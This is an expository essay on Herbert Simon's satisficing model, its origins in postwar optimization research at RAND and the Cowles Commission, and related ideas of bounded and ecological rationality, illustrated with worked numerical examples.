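# Satisficing and the optimizing agent: Herbert Simon's dissent from Cold War rationality and its neglect in AI risk

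## Optimization as the postwar standard of rational choice

Satisficing means searching through options and taking the first one that meets a set standard. Herbert Simon (1916–2001), an American political scientist who later won the Nobel prize in economics, proposed it in the 1950s to describe how people and organizations actually decide. He contrasted it with optimizing (or maximizing), which means choosing the available option that scores highest on a given measure. Simon also helped to found artificial intelligence, and the early programs he built with Allen Newell worked in a way similar to satisficing. Later writers on the dangers of very capable AI mostly modeled such a machine as an optimizer. It is an open question how much they argued for that model rather than inheriting it from economics and decision theory.

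The view that Simon disputed took shape in the United States in the decade after the Second World War, largely on military money.

### Rationality as a set of rules

*How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind*, by the historians Erickson, Klein, Daston and colleagues (2013), uses the term "Cold War rationality" for the belief that a finite, well-defined set of rules could capture what it is to be rational, and that whoever had the rules could apply them without judgment. The "rational actor" who followed them might be a business firm, a chess player, a computer or a nuclear superpower. This belief would have seemed odd in earlier centuries. When Charles Babbage designed his calculating engines in the nineteenth century, he concluded that even complex computation took little or no intelligence.

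In one of the book's examples, from 1952, Merrill Flood, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, had his three teenage children bid for a babysitting job in a reverse auction, where the lowest bid wins. They were allowed to form a coalition, which could have made them better off as a group. After a week they had reached no agreement, and the winning bid was ninety cents, which was grossly irrational by Flood's table of payoffs. He thought that nations at war made much the same mistake when they failed to split the difference. By then Flood was skeptical that game theory applied to anything beyond trivial parlor games. But Erickson and colleagues point out that neither he nor his fellow analysts doubted that rationality would turn out to consist of rules.

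The publisher's summary of *How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind* describes Cold War rationality as "optimizing, formal, algorithmic, and mechanical". A rule can have the last three properties without optimizing. "Take the first apartment under $1,500" is a mechanical rule, but it won't necessarily find the best apartment. *How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind* treats rules, rather than optimization, as the assumption that everyone shared. According to the book, Simon's program of modeling thought with heuristics (rules that shorten a search and often work but carry no guarantee) clashed with the economists' imperative to optimize, which is one reason historians still disagree about where to place him.

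The label "Cold War rationality" also covers less than it might seem to. *A Tale of Two Rationalities* (Foka-Kavalieraki, 2025) separates this axiomatic tradition from the University of Chicago's economics department, where Milton Friedman and his colleagues kept a rational model of behavior but distrusted abstract formalism and preferred to study choices in real markets. In *The historical contingency of rationality*, van Dongen (2014) complains that the 2013 book leaves the rise of Cold War rationality largely unexplained, given how few successful practical uses game theory had. He suggests, only as a hypothesis, that game theory's early conclusions suited the military and political elites who paid for it.

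### RAND, the Cowles Commission and Project SCOOP

Three organizations matter most in the history of the optimizing view. RAND, short for "research and development", began as a project in December 1945 and became a division of the Douglas Aircraft Company in Santa Monica, California, in March 1946. Its agreement with the Air Force left it free to start its own research, according to Invention and Technology's *How Rand Invented The Postwar World*. Its staff used that freedom to work on weapons engineering, logic, computing and game theory.

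Alfred Cowles, a wealthy investment adviser, founded the Cowles Commission for Research in Economics in Colorado in 1932, hoping that mathematics and statistics would improve predictions of the stock market. They did not help his business, but he kept funding the commission, which moved to the University of Chicago in 1939. Tjalling Koopmans became its research director in 1948 and turned it toward the mathematics of optimization (Takami 2019, *The Role of the Cowles Commission and RAND Corporation*).

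The Air Force set up Project SCOOP (Scientific Computation of Optimum Programs) in June 1947 to speed up its planning. George Dantzig, the project's chief mathematician, had spent the war doing such planning with desk calculators. In *Programming of Interdependent Activities*, Dantzig and Wood (1949) used "programming" to mean scheduling activities that have to share limited supplies, since the word did not yet mean writing computer code.

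The same people moved between these places. In January 1949 Koopmans signed a contract with RAND for work on the theory of resource allocation, and that June he used it to bring some fifty people to a conference in Chicago. *Siting the New Economic Science* (Düppe and Weintraub 2013) lists among them Dantzig and other Air Force planners, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Paul Samuelson, and Simon, who came as part of the Cowles group. Düppe and Weintraub and the historian Philip Mirowski agree that the techniques circulated, but they disagree about how much RAND's money shaped the resulting economics. Mirowski has called RAND the primary intellectual influence on Cowles in the 1950s. Düppe and Weintraub answer that RAND did not care what shape economics took as a discipline, and that several Cowles theorists had no connection with it.

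### Three ways of computing a best choice

Utility is a number that stands for how much a chooser values an outcome. Suppose a woman must choose between $400 for certain and a coin toss that pays $1,000 or nothing. Set the utility of nothing at 0 and the utility of $1,000 at 10; the two end points are arbitrary, as on a thermometer. To place $400 on the scale, ask her what chance of winning $1,000 (and otherwise nothing) she would find exactly as good as the $400. If she answers 60 percent, then $400 has a utility of 6. The *expected utility* of an option is the utility of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, and summed:

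EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

For the coin toss this gives 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, which is less than 6. She should take the $400, even though the toss pays $500 on average.

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave this procedure its standing in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), which set out axioms for preferences among gambles. In their usual modern form, the axioms require that the chooser can rank any two gambles; that her rankings are never circular; that no outcome is so good or so bad that a change in the odds cannot make up for it; and that if she prefers one gamble to another, she still does when each is mixed with the same third gamble in the same proportion. If her preferences satisfy these axioms, one can assign utilities to the outcomes so that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The theorem describes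 the pattern of her choices and doesn't require her to calculate anything.

Expected utility needs probabilities, and an opponent who is trying to outguess you does not supply them. For that case von Neumann had *minimax*, the rule of choosing so that the largest loss one can suffer is as small as possible. Suppose a convoy can sail north or south, and the enemy can search only one of the two routes:

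| | Enemy searches north | Enemy searches south |
|---|---|---|
| Convoy sails north | 3 ships lost | 2 ships lost |
| Convoy sails south | 1 ship lost | 6 ships lost |

The commander loses at most three ships by sailing north and at most six by sailing south, so the minimax choice is north. He can do slightly better by rolling a die and sailing south only on a six. If the enemy searches north, the average loss is then 5/6 × 3 + 1/6 × 1, or about 2.67 ships. If the enemy searches south, it is 5/6 × 2 + 1/6 × 6, again about 2.67. Von Neumann had proved in 1928 that in every finite game like this one, where one side's loss is the other's gain, the smallest average loss that one player can guarantee equals the largest that the other can force.

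*Linear programming* deals with limited resources instead of opponents. Suppose a depot overhauls two types of aircraft engine. An engine of type A needs two mechanic-days and one day in a repair bay; type B needs one of each. The depot has 60 mechanic-days and 40 bay-days, and the planners value an overhauled A at 3 and a B at 2. They want to maximize 3A + 2B while keeping 2A + B at or below 60 and A + B at or below 40. On a graph, these limits enclose a four-sided region of possible plans, and because every relation is a straight line, at least one corner of the region is a best plan.

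Dantzig's *simplex method*, which he devised in 1947, uses this fact by moving from corner to corner as long as the value rises. It starts with no engines, worth 0, then moves to thirty of type A alone, worth 90, and then to twenty of each type, worth 100. The next corner, forty of type B alone, is worth only 80, so the method stops at twenty of each. Choosing the odds in the convoy game is also a linear program, and Dantzig (1963) applied the simplex method to games of that sort in *Linear Programming and Extensions*, the textbook he published at RAND.

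In all of these examples, somebody has already fixed the options: two payments, two routes (and the odds of taking each), or every mix of engines within the depot's capacity. Somebody has also reduced everything that matters to a single measure, whether utility, ships lost or the value of engines. The remaining rule is to pick the option with the best score, and applying it takes only arithmetic. The calculation leaves out where the options came from and how much work it took to find and score them.

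When Dantzig presented his work to the Econometric Society in 1948, the statistician Harold Hotelling objected that "the world is nonlinear." According to the National Academy of Sciences (2024), von Neumann defended Dantzig by saying that if an application satisfies the axioms of the model, use the model, and otherwise do not. This is a fair defense of the mathematics, but someone still has to decide whether a real problem satisfies the axioms, and that decision calls for the kind of judgment that the rules were supposed to make unnecessary.

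### What planners could compute around 1950

A more immediate difficulty was that hardly anyone could carry out the calculations. In the autumn of 1947 Jack Laderman, at the National Bureau of Standards, tried the simplex method on the economist George Stigler's problem of finding the cheapest diet that meets a set of nutritional requirements. It had nine equations and 77 unknowns, and nine clerks with hand-operated calculators needed 120 man-days to find the answer, $39.69 a year in 1939 prices. Stigler had already made an educated guess by a heuristic method, and the University of Cambridge's *History of the Diet Problem* gives his figure as $39.93. The clerks' answer improved on it by 24 cents, or about 0.6 percent. One diet problem proves little about heuristics in general, but it shows how much labor a small improvement on a heuristic could take.

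Electronic computers helped, though slowly at first. In 1951 the SEAC, a machine that the Bureau of Standards built with Air Force money, took 18 hours to solve a deployment problem with 48 equations and 71 variables. The UNIVAC that the Air Force installed in the Pentagon basement in 1952 could handle 250 equations and 500 variables. Saul Gass, an early member of the field, gave these figures at an event reported in *Air Force Salutes Project SCOOP* (2007), published by INFORMS, the professional society for operations research. Alex Orden, who had directed the SEAC work, said at the same event that the Air Force had wanted plans with about 25,000 activities in 36 time stages. Such a plan would have some 900,000 variables, 1,800 times as many as the UNIVAC could handle.

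SCOOP's staff instead rearranged their problems into "triangular" models, in which the planner fixes a first quantity and then computes each of the others in turn from those already known. If a war plan calls for 100 sorties and each sortie uses two tons of fuel, the plan requires 200 tons. Carrying that fuel at ten tons to a truck takes 20 trucks, which need 40 drivers at two to a truck. A clerk or a slow machine can follow such a chain through hundreds of thousands of steps. But the method produces only one plan, with no alternatives to compare it to, so the planner doesn't learn whether a pipeline would have been cheaper than the trucks.

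Klein's *The Cold War Hot House for Modeling Strategies* describes the resulting decisions on bombs, fuel, spare parts and personnel as computationally achievable but sub-optimal, and observes that the procedure mimicked the Air Force's own hierarchy, with orders passing down from the top. Although the office had "optimum" in its name, it accepted less than the optimum in its largest plans. Its members still treated the optimum as the standard for a rational decision and attributed the shortfall to the computing machinery available. In 2007 Orden recalled the triangular models as an intermediate stage, and said that later work had fulfilled the hope of applying the simplex method to problems of that size.

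Even when analysts could derive an optimal rule, it was not always used. RAND's early logistics studies produced optimal rules for stocking parts, but Klein (2015), in *Implementation Rationality*, reports that RAND economists and Air Force staff were often unhappy with resistance to using such results.

Simon came to optimization from the study of administration. He took his first degree, in political science, at the University of Chicago in 1936, then worked on the management of city governments, first for the International City Managers' Association and later at Berkeley. His doctoral thesis at Chicago was on decision-making in organizations, as was his first major book, *Administrative Behavior* (1947). He was then teaching at the Illinois Institute of Technology, where his duties included teaching constitutional law to engineers, and had begun to attend the Cowles Commission. There,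 according to the INFORMS biography, he learned linear programming and encountered game theory. In 1949 he moved to the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh to help build its new business school. That year the school won a three-year grant from Project SCOOP and the Bureau of the Budget to study planning inside firms. By the early 1950s Simon was also a consultant to RAND.

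## Satisficing: Simon's model of choice from 1953 to 1955

In the summer of 1952 Simon worked out a new way of describing choice in discussions with Herbert Bohnert, Norman Dalkey, Gerald Thompson and Robert Wolfson. He wrote it up in RAND paper P-365, *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1953), which proposed a model for "organisms of limited computational ability". He published a revised version under the same title in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 1955, and *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) dates the idea of satisficing to that article. Neither version contains the word "satisficing", which Simon adopted soon afterward. The 1955 article does not contain "bounded rationality" either, as McSweeney points out in *Introduction to A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*. Simon wrote about "satisfactory" payoffs and the *aspiration level*, the standard that an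 option must meet to count as good enough.

Any model of rational choice treats some things as given and the rest as under the chooser's control. The usual givens are the options, the way options lead to payoffs, and the chooser's preferences among payoffs. Simon added the chooser's limits to these givens. He thought an animal's capacity for calculation could restrict what it can do, just as its top speed does. Part of what theorists call the environment might therefore lie "within the skin" of the organism.

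### The elements of a choice and three rules

Simon built the model from six elements:

- A, the set of all options open to the chooser
- A₀, the options in A that the chooser actually considers
- S, the set of possible outcomes
- V(s), the payoff, a number for how much the chooser values outcome s
- Sₐ, the outcomes that might follow if the chooser takes option a
- Pₐ(s), the probability of outcome s if the chooser takes option a

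Game theory already had most of this. In a payoff table like the one for the convoy, the rows are the options, the cells are the outcomes, and the numbers in the cells are the payoffs. The set A₀ has no counterpart there. It accounts for the limits on what people consider, since someone selling a house chooses only among the ways of selling it that have occurred to her.

With these elements Simon could state the two standard rules and then his own. The minimax rule becomes "max-min" when the numbers are gains instead of losses:

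Max-min: choose the a in A for which the smallest V(s) in Sₐ is as large as possible.

Expected value: choose the a in A for which Σ V(s)Pₐ(s) is as large as possible.

Under Simon's rule, the agent finds a set S′ of satisfactory outcomes, then looks for an alternative a whose possible outcomes Sₐ all lie in S′.

Suppose a woman regards any price of $15,000 or more as satisfactory. She can sell at auction, through an agent or to a dealer, and the market is equally likely to be weak or strong.

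| | Weak market | Strong market | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction | $12,000 | $26,000 | $19,000 |
| Agent | $15,500 | $19,000 | $17,250 |
| Dealer | $16,000 | $16,000 | $16,000 |

If she cares only about the money, she chooses the auction under the expected-value rule. Under max-min she chooses the dealer, whose worst price is the highest of the three. Under Simon's rule she rejects the auction because it might bring only $12,000, and either of the others is acceptable. If she considers the options in the order of the table, she hires the agent and never calls the dealer.

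An option passes Simon's test if and only if its worst possible outcome is satisfactory. He therefore judged each option by its worst case, as max-min does, but compared it with a fixed standard instead of with the other options. In the RAND paper he also set fixed standards for rules that use probabilities. Under one rule, an option is acceptable if its expected payoff is at least some constant k. Under another, it is acceptable if the probability of a payoff below k is no greater than a small number ε. With k at $17,000, the auction and the agent would both pass the first rule. In 1953, then, a chooser could satisfice by calculating expected values without looking for the highest one.

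Simon left both of these variants out of the 1955 article. This was a loss, because almost every option carries some small chance of a bad outcome, so a rule that requires every possible outcome to be satisfactory would reject nearly every option.

### Payoffs with two or three values

The first simplification is to let V(s) take only a few values. In the RAND paper Simon used three values, 1, 0 and −1. In chess they stand for a win, a draw and a loss. For the owner of a house they might stand for "very satisfactory" (a price above $15,000), "acceptable" ($15,000) and "unsatisfactory" (below $15,000). In the article he also allowed just two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. He remarked that a psychologist would draw the line at the owner's aspiration level, and an economist at the price that leaves the owner indifferent between selling and not selling. These prices can differ, because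 an owner who is indifferent between keeping the house and selling it for $13,000 may still hold out for $15,000.

Simon saw the obvious objection that $16,000 and $25,000 are both very satisfactory but any rational seller would prefer $25,000. He had two replies. One was that buyers may arrive one after another, and the seller may have to accept or refuse each offer before she hears the next. She then never has to choose between $16,000 and $25,000. She only has to decide whether to take $16,000 today, and an acceptance price is enough for that. (He took up how to set that price rationally in an appendix to the 1955 article.) If several offers arrive together, she considers the highest, so the procedure still involves a little maximizing.

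Simon also replied that a payoff with only a few levels may be a fair approximation to a smoother one. If each extra thousand dollars matters less to the seller than the one before, her utility curve flattens as the price rises, and a step can approximate it. This works only where the curve is fairly flat above the acceptance price. Klein interprets Simon's drawing of the curve and the step as a contrast between a chooser with unlimited computing power and one for whom full optimization is too demanding. That contrast is the subject of the paper as a whole, but the argument that accompanies the drawing is about the diminishing value of money.

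Simple payoffs were also less of a departure from orthodox theory than they may seem. Simon noted in 1955 that the statistician Abraham Wald had introduced the same kind of function to make problems in statistical decision theory computable.

### Gathering information only where it matters

So far the chooser knows what each option might lead to. At the other extreme, any option might lead to any outcome as far as she knows, and finding out what every option might lead to would take enormous effort. Simon proposed that she start with a rough idea of which options lead to which outcomes, and decide which outcomes would be satisfactory. She then investigates only the options that seem to lead to those outcomes, and stops when she finds one whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory.

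Simon pointed out that a chooser who succeeds in this can be certain that more information would not improve her choice. This is true only because he had already simplified the payoffs so that none is higher than "satisfactory". In dollar terms, the seller who took $16,000 could still have gained from learning about a buyer willing to pay $25,000.

Simon thought that chess players use much the same procedure in the middle and end of a game. Suppose White is about to make his 20th move and thinks about positions he might reach by the 30th. Some of these are clearly won. He picks a move that leads to one of them if Black replies in a certain way, and then goes through Black's other replies. Some may lead to other positions that he now recognizes as won, and he adds these to his list. If he finds a reply after which he is not clearly winning, he may drop the move and try another. A player who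 did this would be looking for a "good" move instead of the "best" one. He would only need to notice when a won position had turned into a drawn or lost one, and would not have to grade every position on a fine scale from −1 to 1.

Simon tried this on two chess combinations, each about eight moves long, and found he needed to explore only about 100 lines of play to analyze each one completely. For comparison, he put the number of legal sequences for eight moves by each player at about 10²⁴ in the 1955 article, which works out to roughly 32 legal moves per turn.

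The reduction is enormous, but it comes from one man's experiment with two positions. A combination is also a favorable case, since it usually consists of threats that leave the opponent few sensible replies. Simon said the savings depend on the empirical fact that clearly won chess positions are a significant part of all won positions. In the RAND paper he added that the attacker may misjudge some positions, and that the defender looks for the lines that lead to them.

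Much better evidence about chess players now exists. Salant and Spenkuch (2022), in *Complexity and Satisficing*, derived predictions about how an option's complexity affects the chance that people choose it, and tested them on hundreds of millions of moves by highly experienced players. The moves fit the predictions of their satisficing model, including some that contradict those of maximizing models. Unlike Simon's model, theirs also assumes that complexity makes people misperceive an option's value, so their result supports satisficing in general more than it supports his account of how a player searches.

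### Several payoffs that never become one number

People often want things that have no common unit. Simon's example was someone who compares two jobs by salary, climate, pleasantness of work and prestige. Economists usually find out how much of one thing the person would give up for more of another, and use these trade-offs to combine everything into a single ranking. Simon kept the payoffs separate. He wrote them as a list of numbers, the vector (V₁, V₂, …), and set a minimum kᵢ for each Vᵢ. An outcome is satisfactory if Vᵢ ≥ kᵢ for every i.

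This can produce very different choices from maximizing. Suppose a man has three offers and rates each climate out of ten:

| | Salary | Climate |
|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | $9,000 | 3 |
| Job 2 | $7,000 | 7 |
| Job 3 | $6,500 | 9 |

To maximize, he might put a price on each point of climate. If a point is worth $300 to him, job 1 is best, and if it is worth $600, job 3 is best. Job 2 is not the best at any price. But if he wants at least $6,800 and a climate of at least 5, job 2 is the only one he can accept.

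He has avoided saying how many dollars a point of climate is worth, but his minimums now partly determine his choice, as that exchange rate would have. If he lowered the minimum salary to $6,500, job 3 would pass as well. The rule is also rigid, since a job in a perfect climate fails if its salary is one dollar below the minimum. And if he takes the first job that passes, he may miss another that is better in every respect.

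Simon used the same device for two other problems. For a group, the numbers in the list are the payoffs to each member, and a plan is satisfactory if everyone gets at least their minimum. For a single person facing uncertainty, the numbers are the payoffs in each possible outcome, and the minimum is a guaranteed payoff. He observed that the maximizing model runs into trouble in all three cases because the payoffs have no complete ordering. Economists had dealt with the cases separately, using many-player game theory for groups, trade-off curves for individuals with several aims, and probabilities or a form of minimax for uncertainty.

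### Rising and falling aspiration levels

None of these rules guarantees that a satisfactory option exists, or that there is only one, so Simon added further rules. He observed that people often examine options one at a time, and suggested assuming in the model that they choose the first satisfactory one they find. The choice then depends on the order of the search. The owner of a house considers buyers in the order they turn up. A chess player who finds a forced checkmate usually plays it without looking for another. Simon admitted that he had no theory of the order in which players examine moves, so if there were two forced mates, his model could not predict which one the player would choose.

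He then let the aspiration level change. It rises when the chooser finds satisfactory options easily and falls when she struggles to find them. He called this a "vague principle" and said one could define it formally in several ways. For example, the owner of a house might start by asking $17,000 and lower her price by $500 after each offer she refuses. She turns down $14,500, then $15,200, then $15,600. Her price is now $15,500, so she accepts the next offer of $15,700.

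In this way, a falling standard produces a solution, as long as offers keep coming and don't fall faster than her price does. A rising standard rules out options until few are left, which Simon called "near-uniqueness". Someone who repeatedly faced the same fixed list of options, and raised their standard whenever more than one passed, would end up with the best one. But Simon's aspiration level responds to how hard the search is, so it may settle well below the best.

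The chooser can also keep her standard and widen A₀, the set of options she considers. If no local buyer will pay enough, the owner might advertise in the next town. When satisfactory options are easy to find, A₀ narrows again. Simon thought that organisms differ in how much they rely on each adjustment, and he called those that widen the search instead of lowering the standard more persistent. He also thought that upward and downward adjustments are probably not symmetrical.

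In 1955 Simon added informal evidence on this point. He had given students and friends the "hot-dog stand" problem, devised by the economist Franco Modigliani, in which the payoff depends heavily on a very uncertain event. They disliked an option that promised either a very large profit or ruin, with no way to compute the odds, and tried to invent safer options that the problem did not offer. Simon gave no numbers, so this is only an anecdote, but their behavior is hard to describe with a theory that starts from a fixed list of options.

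The model leaves out much of how one choice affects the next. A choice made today may change the payoffs available tomorrow, and planning the whole sequence in advance would soon exceed anyone's capacity for calculation. Simon therefore suggested splitting each payoff into an immediate gain and the value of the chooser's resulting position, much as a household divides its income between consumption and saving. Experience can also change the payoffs, since an organism has to eat cheese to find out how much it likes it. Simon mentioned this but did not try to build it into the model.

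### From the RAND paper to the journal article

Simon developed the paper further at the Cowles Commission, under a contract with the Office of Naval Research, and finished it with a grant from the Ford Foundation. Chirat et al. (2022), in *Herbert Simon’s experience at the Cowles Commission (1947–1954)*, emphasize that he and the commission both wanted to formalize human decision-making. He disagreed with the economists there about how people choose, but he stated his disagreement in their mathematics.

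The new introduction is about "economic man", who knows his circumstances well, has stable preferences and can calculate which option ranks highest. Simon now claimed there was "a complete lack of evidence" that people make such calculations in choices of any complexity. He had little evidence for his own account either, which he said rested on "casual empiricism". He had written in 1953 that people are believed to use his simplifications sometimes, but in 1955 he wrote that they appear to use them often, though he reported no systematic study that would justify the change.

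Simon cut some remarks on attack and counterattack in chess and added a comparison with linear programming, where planners distinguish between finding a feasible program, which stays within the limits, and finding the optimal one. If the planners ask only that the payoff exceed some amount, this requirement becomes one more limit, and they can stop at the first program that meets them all. In the engine depot example, planners who ask for a value of at least 85 can stop at thirty engines of type A, worth 90. Simon thought this good enough for practical purposes if the planners set the required payoff "reasonably".

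Simon also meant the model to help explain organizations. If everyone in a firm were as rational as economic man, there would be little to explain about its internal structure. But people with limited knowledge simplify the world in order to choose, and he thought the gap between their simplified picture and reality accounted for much of what goes on inside organizations.

Between the RAND paper and the 1955 article, Simon changed a phrase that matters to whether satisficing is really an alternative to optimizing. In the RAND paper he wrote that he wanted to take account of both the internal and the external constraints "that define the problem of optimization for the organism". In the 1955 article this became "the problem of rationality for the organism". Under the earlier wording, a poor memory or slow calculation is one more constraint within which the organism optimizes, so satisficing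 could simply be how an organism with limited powers of calculation optimizes.

A single changed word is weak evidence, however. Just before it, both versions describe mental limits as possible givens "in an optimization problem". Both also say that the approximations organisms use may not be the best ones, even for the amount of calculation they can manage. Simon used the language of optimization to say where mental limits belong in a theory of choice, but the chooser he then described does not optimize. He did not write down the organism's optimization problem in 1953, or claim that satisficing solves it.

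Simon's "central argument" in the article was that an organism generally doesn't know the cost of finding new options and has no weights for comparing several kinds of payoff. If it could measure payoffs and search costs in the same units, one could work out the optimal length of its search. He did not think that this made the two approaches incompatible. An organism might adjust its aspiration level rationally, and judging which of two procedures is more rational usually requires a broader standard that covers both.

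Both versions offer the model as a guide to good decisions as well as a description of actual ones. Artinger and colleagues reviewed more than sixty years of research and concluded that satisficing typically does worse than optimizing when the probabilities are known, but can be highly effective when they are not. Simon also wrote that a computer taking an intelligence test would look like a genius on some parts and a moron on others, and suggested that new definitions of rationality might help people design machines that did better on the parts that computers failed.

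## Bounded rationality and what it is not

Simon had a model of choice several years before he named the general idea behind it. He introduced the term "bounded rationality" in *Models of Man* (1957), a collection of his papers that includes the 1955 article. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* traces the term to page 198 of that book and refers readers to a 2005 history of the concept by Klaes and Sent.

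On that page Simon stated the principle that people can formulate and solve only problems much smaller than the ones they would have to solve to behave with objective rationality in the real world, or even to come reasonably close. He concluded, as he had in 1955, that people have to simplify a situation in order to choose, so a choice can be rational given their model of it and still be far from the best one in reality. Simon's *Rationality, bounded* (2008), a dictionary entry republished after his death, defines bounded rationality more briefly as rational choice that allows for the chooser's limited knowledge and limited capacity to compute.

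Rationality is bounded when a mind's capacity is small relative to the problems it faces. Everyone reaches their limits in chess, though not in choosing between a quarter and a dime. "Bounded" therefore does not mean "foolish", and a much more powerful chooser would also be bounded if its problems were large enough.

Bounded rationality describes a chooser's situation, while satisficing is one of several procedures for dealing with it. A chess master who plays many weaker opponents at once has a few seconds for each move, and may play the one that a familiar pattern brings to mind. Someone else may copy a neighbor or follow a habit. A person can also satisfice without being near their limits. If the owner of the house had ten offers on her desk and took the first one above $15,000, she would have satisficed, although she could have found the highest offer in a minute.

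### An animal that looks for food

In "Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment" (1956), Simon worked out how little an animal needs to survive. His animal has a single need, food, which lies in small heaps far apart on a mostly bare surface. It can see only a short distance and store only enough energy for a limited journey. It wanders at random until it sees a heap, goes straight there, eats, and rests if it has time to spare. It has no map and does not compare heaps.

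To calculate the animal's chances, Simon turned the surface into a maze of branching paths and used four quantities:

- p, the share of branching points that have food
- d, the number of paths that lead on from each point
- v, the number of moves ahead that the animal can see
- H, the number of moves it can make between meals without starving

If the paths never rejoin, there are d points one move ahead, d² points two moves ahead, and dᵛ points at the edge of the animal's sight. Each move therefore brings dᵛ new points into view, and the chance that none of them has food is (1 − p) multiplied by itself dᵛ times. Food at the edge of sight is still v moves away, so the animal has to spot some within H − v moves. The chance that it starves before its next meal is:

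Q = (1 − p)^((H − v) × dᵛ)

Simon also turned the model into a short story, "The Apple", which he included in his autobiography, *Models of My Life*. A man called Hugo lives alone in a castle of windowless rooms, each about ten minutes' walk from end to end. Four or five glass doors lead onward from each room, and he can see five or six rooms ahead, but he can never go back through a door. A few rooms contain a table with a meal on it.

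The story does not give the share of rooms with food. Suppose it is one in 10,000, and that Hugo has four doors to choose from and sees five rooms ahead. Each room he enters then lets him see 4⁵ = 1,024 new rooms, and the chance that at least one has food is about 10 percent. On average he would cross about ten rooms, which takes 100 minutes, before he saw a meal. This fits the story, where he usually sees one within an hour or two. If he can cross 105 rooms between meals, Q is 0.9999 to the power 102,400, or about 1 in 28,000. Each of the other rows in the table changes one assumption.

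| | Chance of starving before the next meal |
|---|---|
| Hugo as described | 1 in 28,000 |
| He can cross 106 rooms between meals | 1 in 31,000 |
| He sees four rooms ahead | 1 in 13 |
| He refuses half of the tables | 1 in 170 |
| One room in 100,000 has food | 1 in 3 |

Sight matters far more than storage here, because each extra room of sight multiplies the number of new rooms in view by four. Hugo searches the same way in every row, but his rule is adequate in the first castle and nearly useless in the last. In *Models of Environment*, Miłkowski (2016) counts the structure of the environment among the most important factors in Simon's account of bounded rationality, and remarks that this might sound surprising today. Simon later compared rational behavior to a pair of scissors whose blades are the chooser's computing abilities and the structure of the task.

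The fourth row corresponds to the point in the story where Hugo discovers that he prefers white French bread to dark rye and walks away from a meal to look for some. His aspiration level has risen, and he spends more of each day searching. He stays safe because he does not insist on French bread at every meal.

The formula gives the risk per meal, so at two meals a day, a risk of 1 in 28,000 means one fatal search about every 38 years on average. The formula also depends on food being scattered at random. If the tables stood in clusters with long empty stretches between them, Hugo might starve even though the same share of rooms had food. Simon's point was that an animal can survive without a utility function or any calculation of the best path, if there is enough food and it can see far enough. He did not claim that the animal's rule was the best possible. An animal that learned which paths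 tend to lead to food would starve less often. He extended the model to animals with several needs, which can also survive without an exchange rate between, say, food and water.

### Substantive and procedural rationality

In *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976), Simon argued that economists and psychologists meant different things by "rational". Behavior is *substantively* rational if it is appropriate for achieving given goals under given conditions, and *procedurally* rational if it results from appropriate deliberation. Someone who hits on the cheapest adequate diet by luck has made the substantively rational choice without deliberating. A careful planner with an out-of-date price list may deliberate well and still buy the wrong food.

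Under the substantive definition, the rational choice depends only on what the chooser wants and on facts about the environment, such as prices and nutrients. Simon thought this explained why economists had felt free to ignore psychology. Once they assumed that a firm maximizes profit and is substantively rational, no discovery about how managers think could affect their analysis.

He gave two kinds of case in which this does not work. One is the traveling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. With 20 cities there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible trips. A shortest one exists, but Simon argued that it makes no sense to prescribe a solution that nobody can find with an acceptable amount of computing. A theory of rationality for such problems has to be about efficient procedures for finding good routes. He also thought that the problem would remain beyond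 all future computers, which was too strong. Mathematicians have since found provably shortest routes through tens of thousands of cities, using methods that avoid listing every trip. As procedures improve, people can optimize in more cases.

The other case is a market with only a few sellers. How much each seller should produce depends on how much the others produce, which depends on what they expect that seller to do. The nineteenth-century French economist Augustin Cournot solved the problem by assuming that each seller treats the others' output as fixed. Simon pointed out that this is an assumption about the sellers' procedure. He thought that without some such assumption the profit-maximizing choice is undefined, so a faster computer would not help. A game theorist could defend Cournot's solution as an equilibrium, in which no seller gains by changing output alone, but a seller has a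 reason to choose the equilibrium output only if she expects the others to choose theirs.

It can be sensible to optimize within a simplified model, and boundedly rational people sometimes do. Simon and three colleagues, for example, designed a rule for setting a factory's production level. They assumed that the factory's costs followed a quadratic curve because this made the best level easy to compute. They did not believe that real costs had exactly this shape, but they expected the best decision in the model to be a good one in the factory. Simon was inclined to call this satisficing too, but that stretches the word well beyond his 1955 rule, and it is clearer to call it optimizing.

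### Errors or adaptations?

Simon described an experiment that shows how differently people can interpret the same behavior. A participant sees a random sequence of X's and O's, 70 percent of them X's, and earns a reward for each correct guess about the next symbol. Someone who always guessed X would be right 70 percent of the time, but almost nobody does this. The only exceptions Simon knew of were some well-known game theorists who had taken part at RAND. Other people look for a pattern and guess X about 70 percent of the time, so they are right in only 58 percent of cases (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

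The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky built a research program, "heuristics and biases", on comparisons of this kind. They measured people's judgments against probability theory and their choices against expected utility, and recorded the errors. In a 1973 study, they gave people short descriptions of a man and asked how likely he was to be an engineer. Some participants learned that the descriptions came from a group of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and others learned the reverse. Bayes' theorem is the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. If a description fits engineers four times as well as lawyers, the theorem gives the man a 63 percent chance of being an engineer in the first group and a 90 percent chance in the second. The participants gave nearly the same answers for both groups. Simon cited the study but also noted experiments, reviewed by Ward Edwards, in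 which people made the opposite mistake and revised their initial estimates too little.

The best argument for this approach is that people often fail by their own standards. The participants in the guessing experiment wanted to be right as often as possible but passed up an easy way to be right more often. Because such errors are systematic, one can predict and sometimes correct them. A fixed standard also protects against excuses, since almost any bad habit would be sensible in some environment.

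The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and the economist Reinhard Selten, who edited *Bounded Rationality: The Adaptive Toolbox* (2001), developed the environmental blade of Simon's scissors. They studied which simple rules succeed in which environments, which Gigerenzer calls "ecological rationality". On this view, the guessing experiment is an odd environment because many sequences outside the laboratory have patterns. If the symbols repeated as X, X, O, someone who looked for the pattern could soon be right every time, while someone who always guessed X would be right two times in three.

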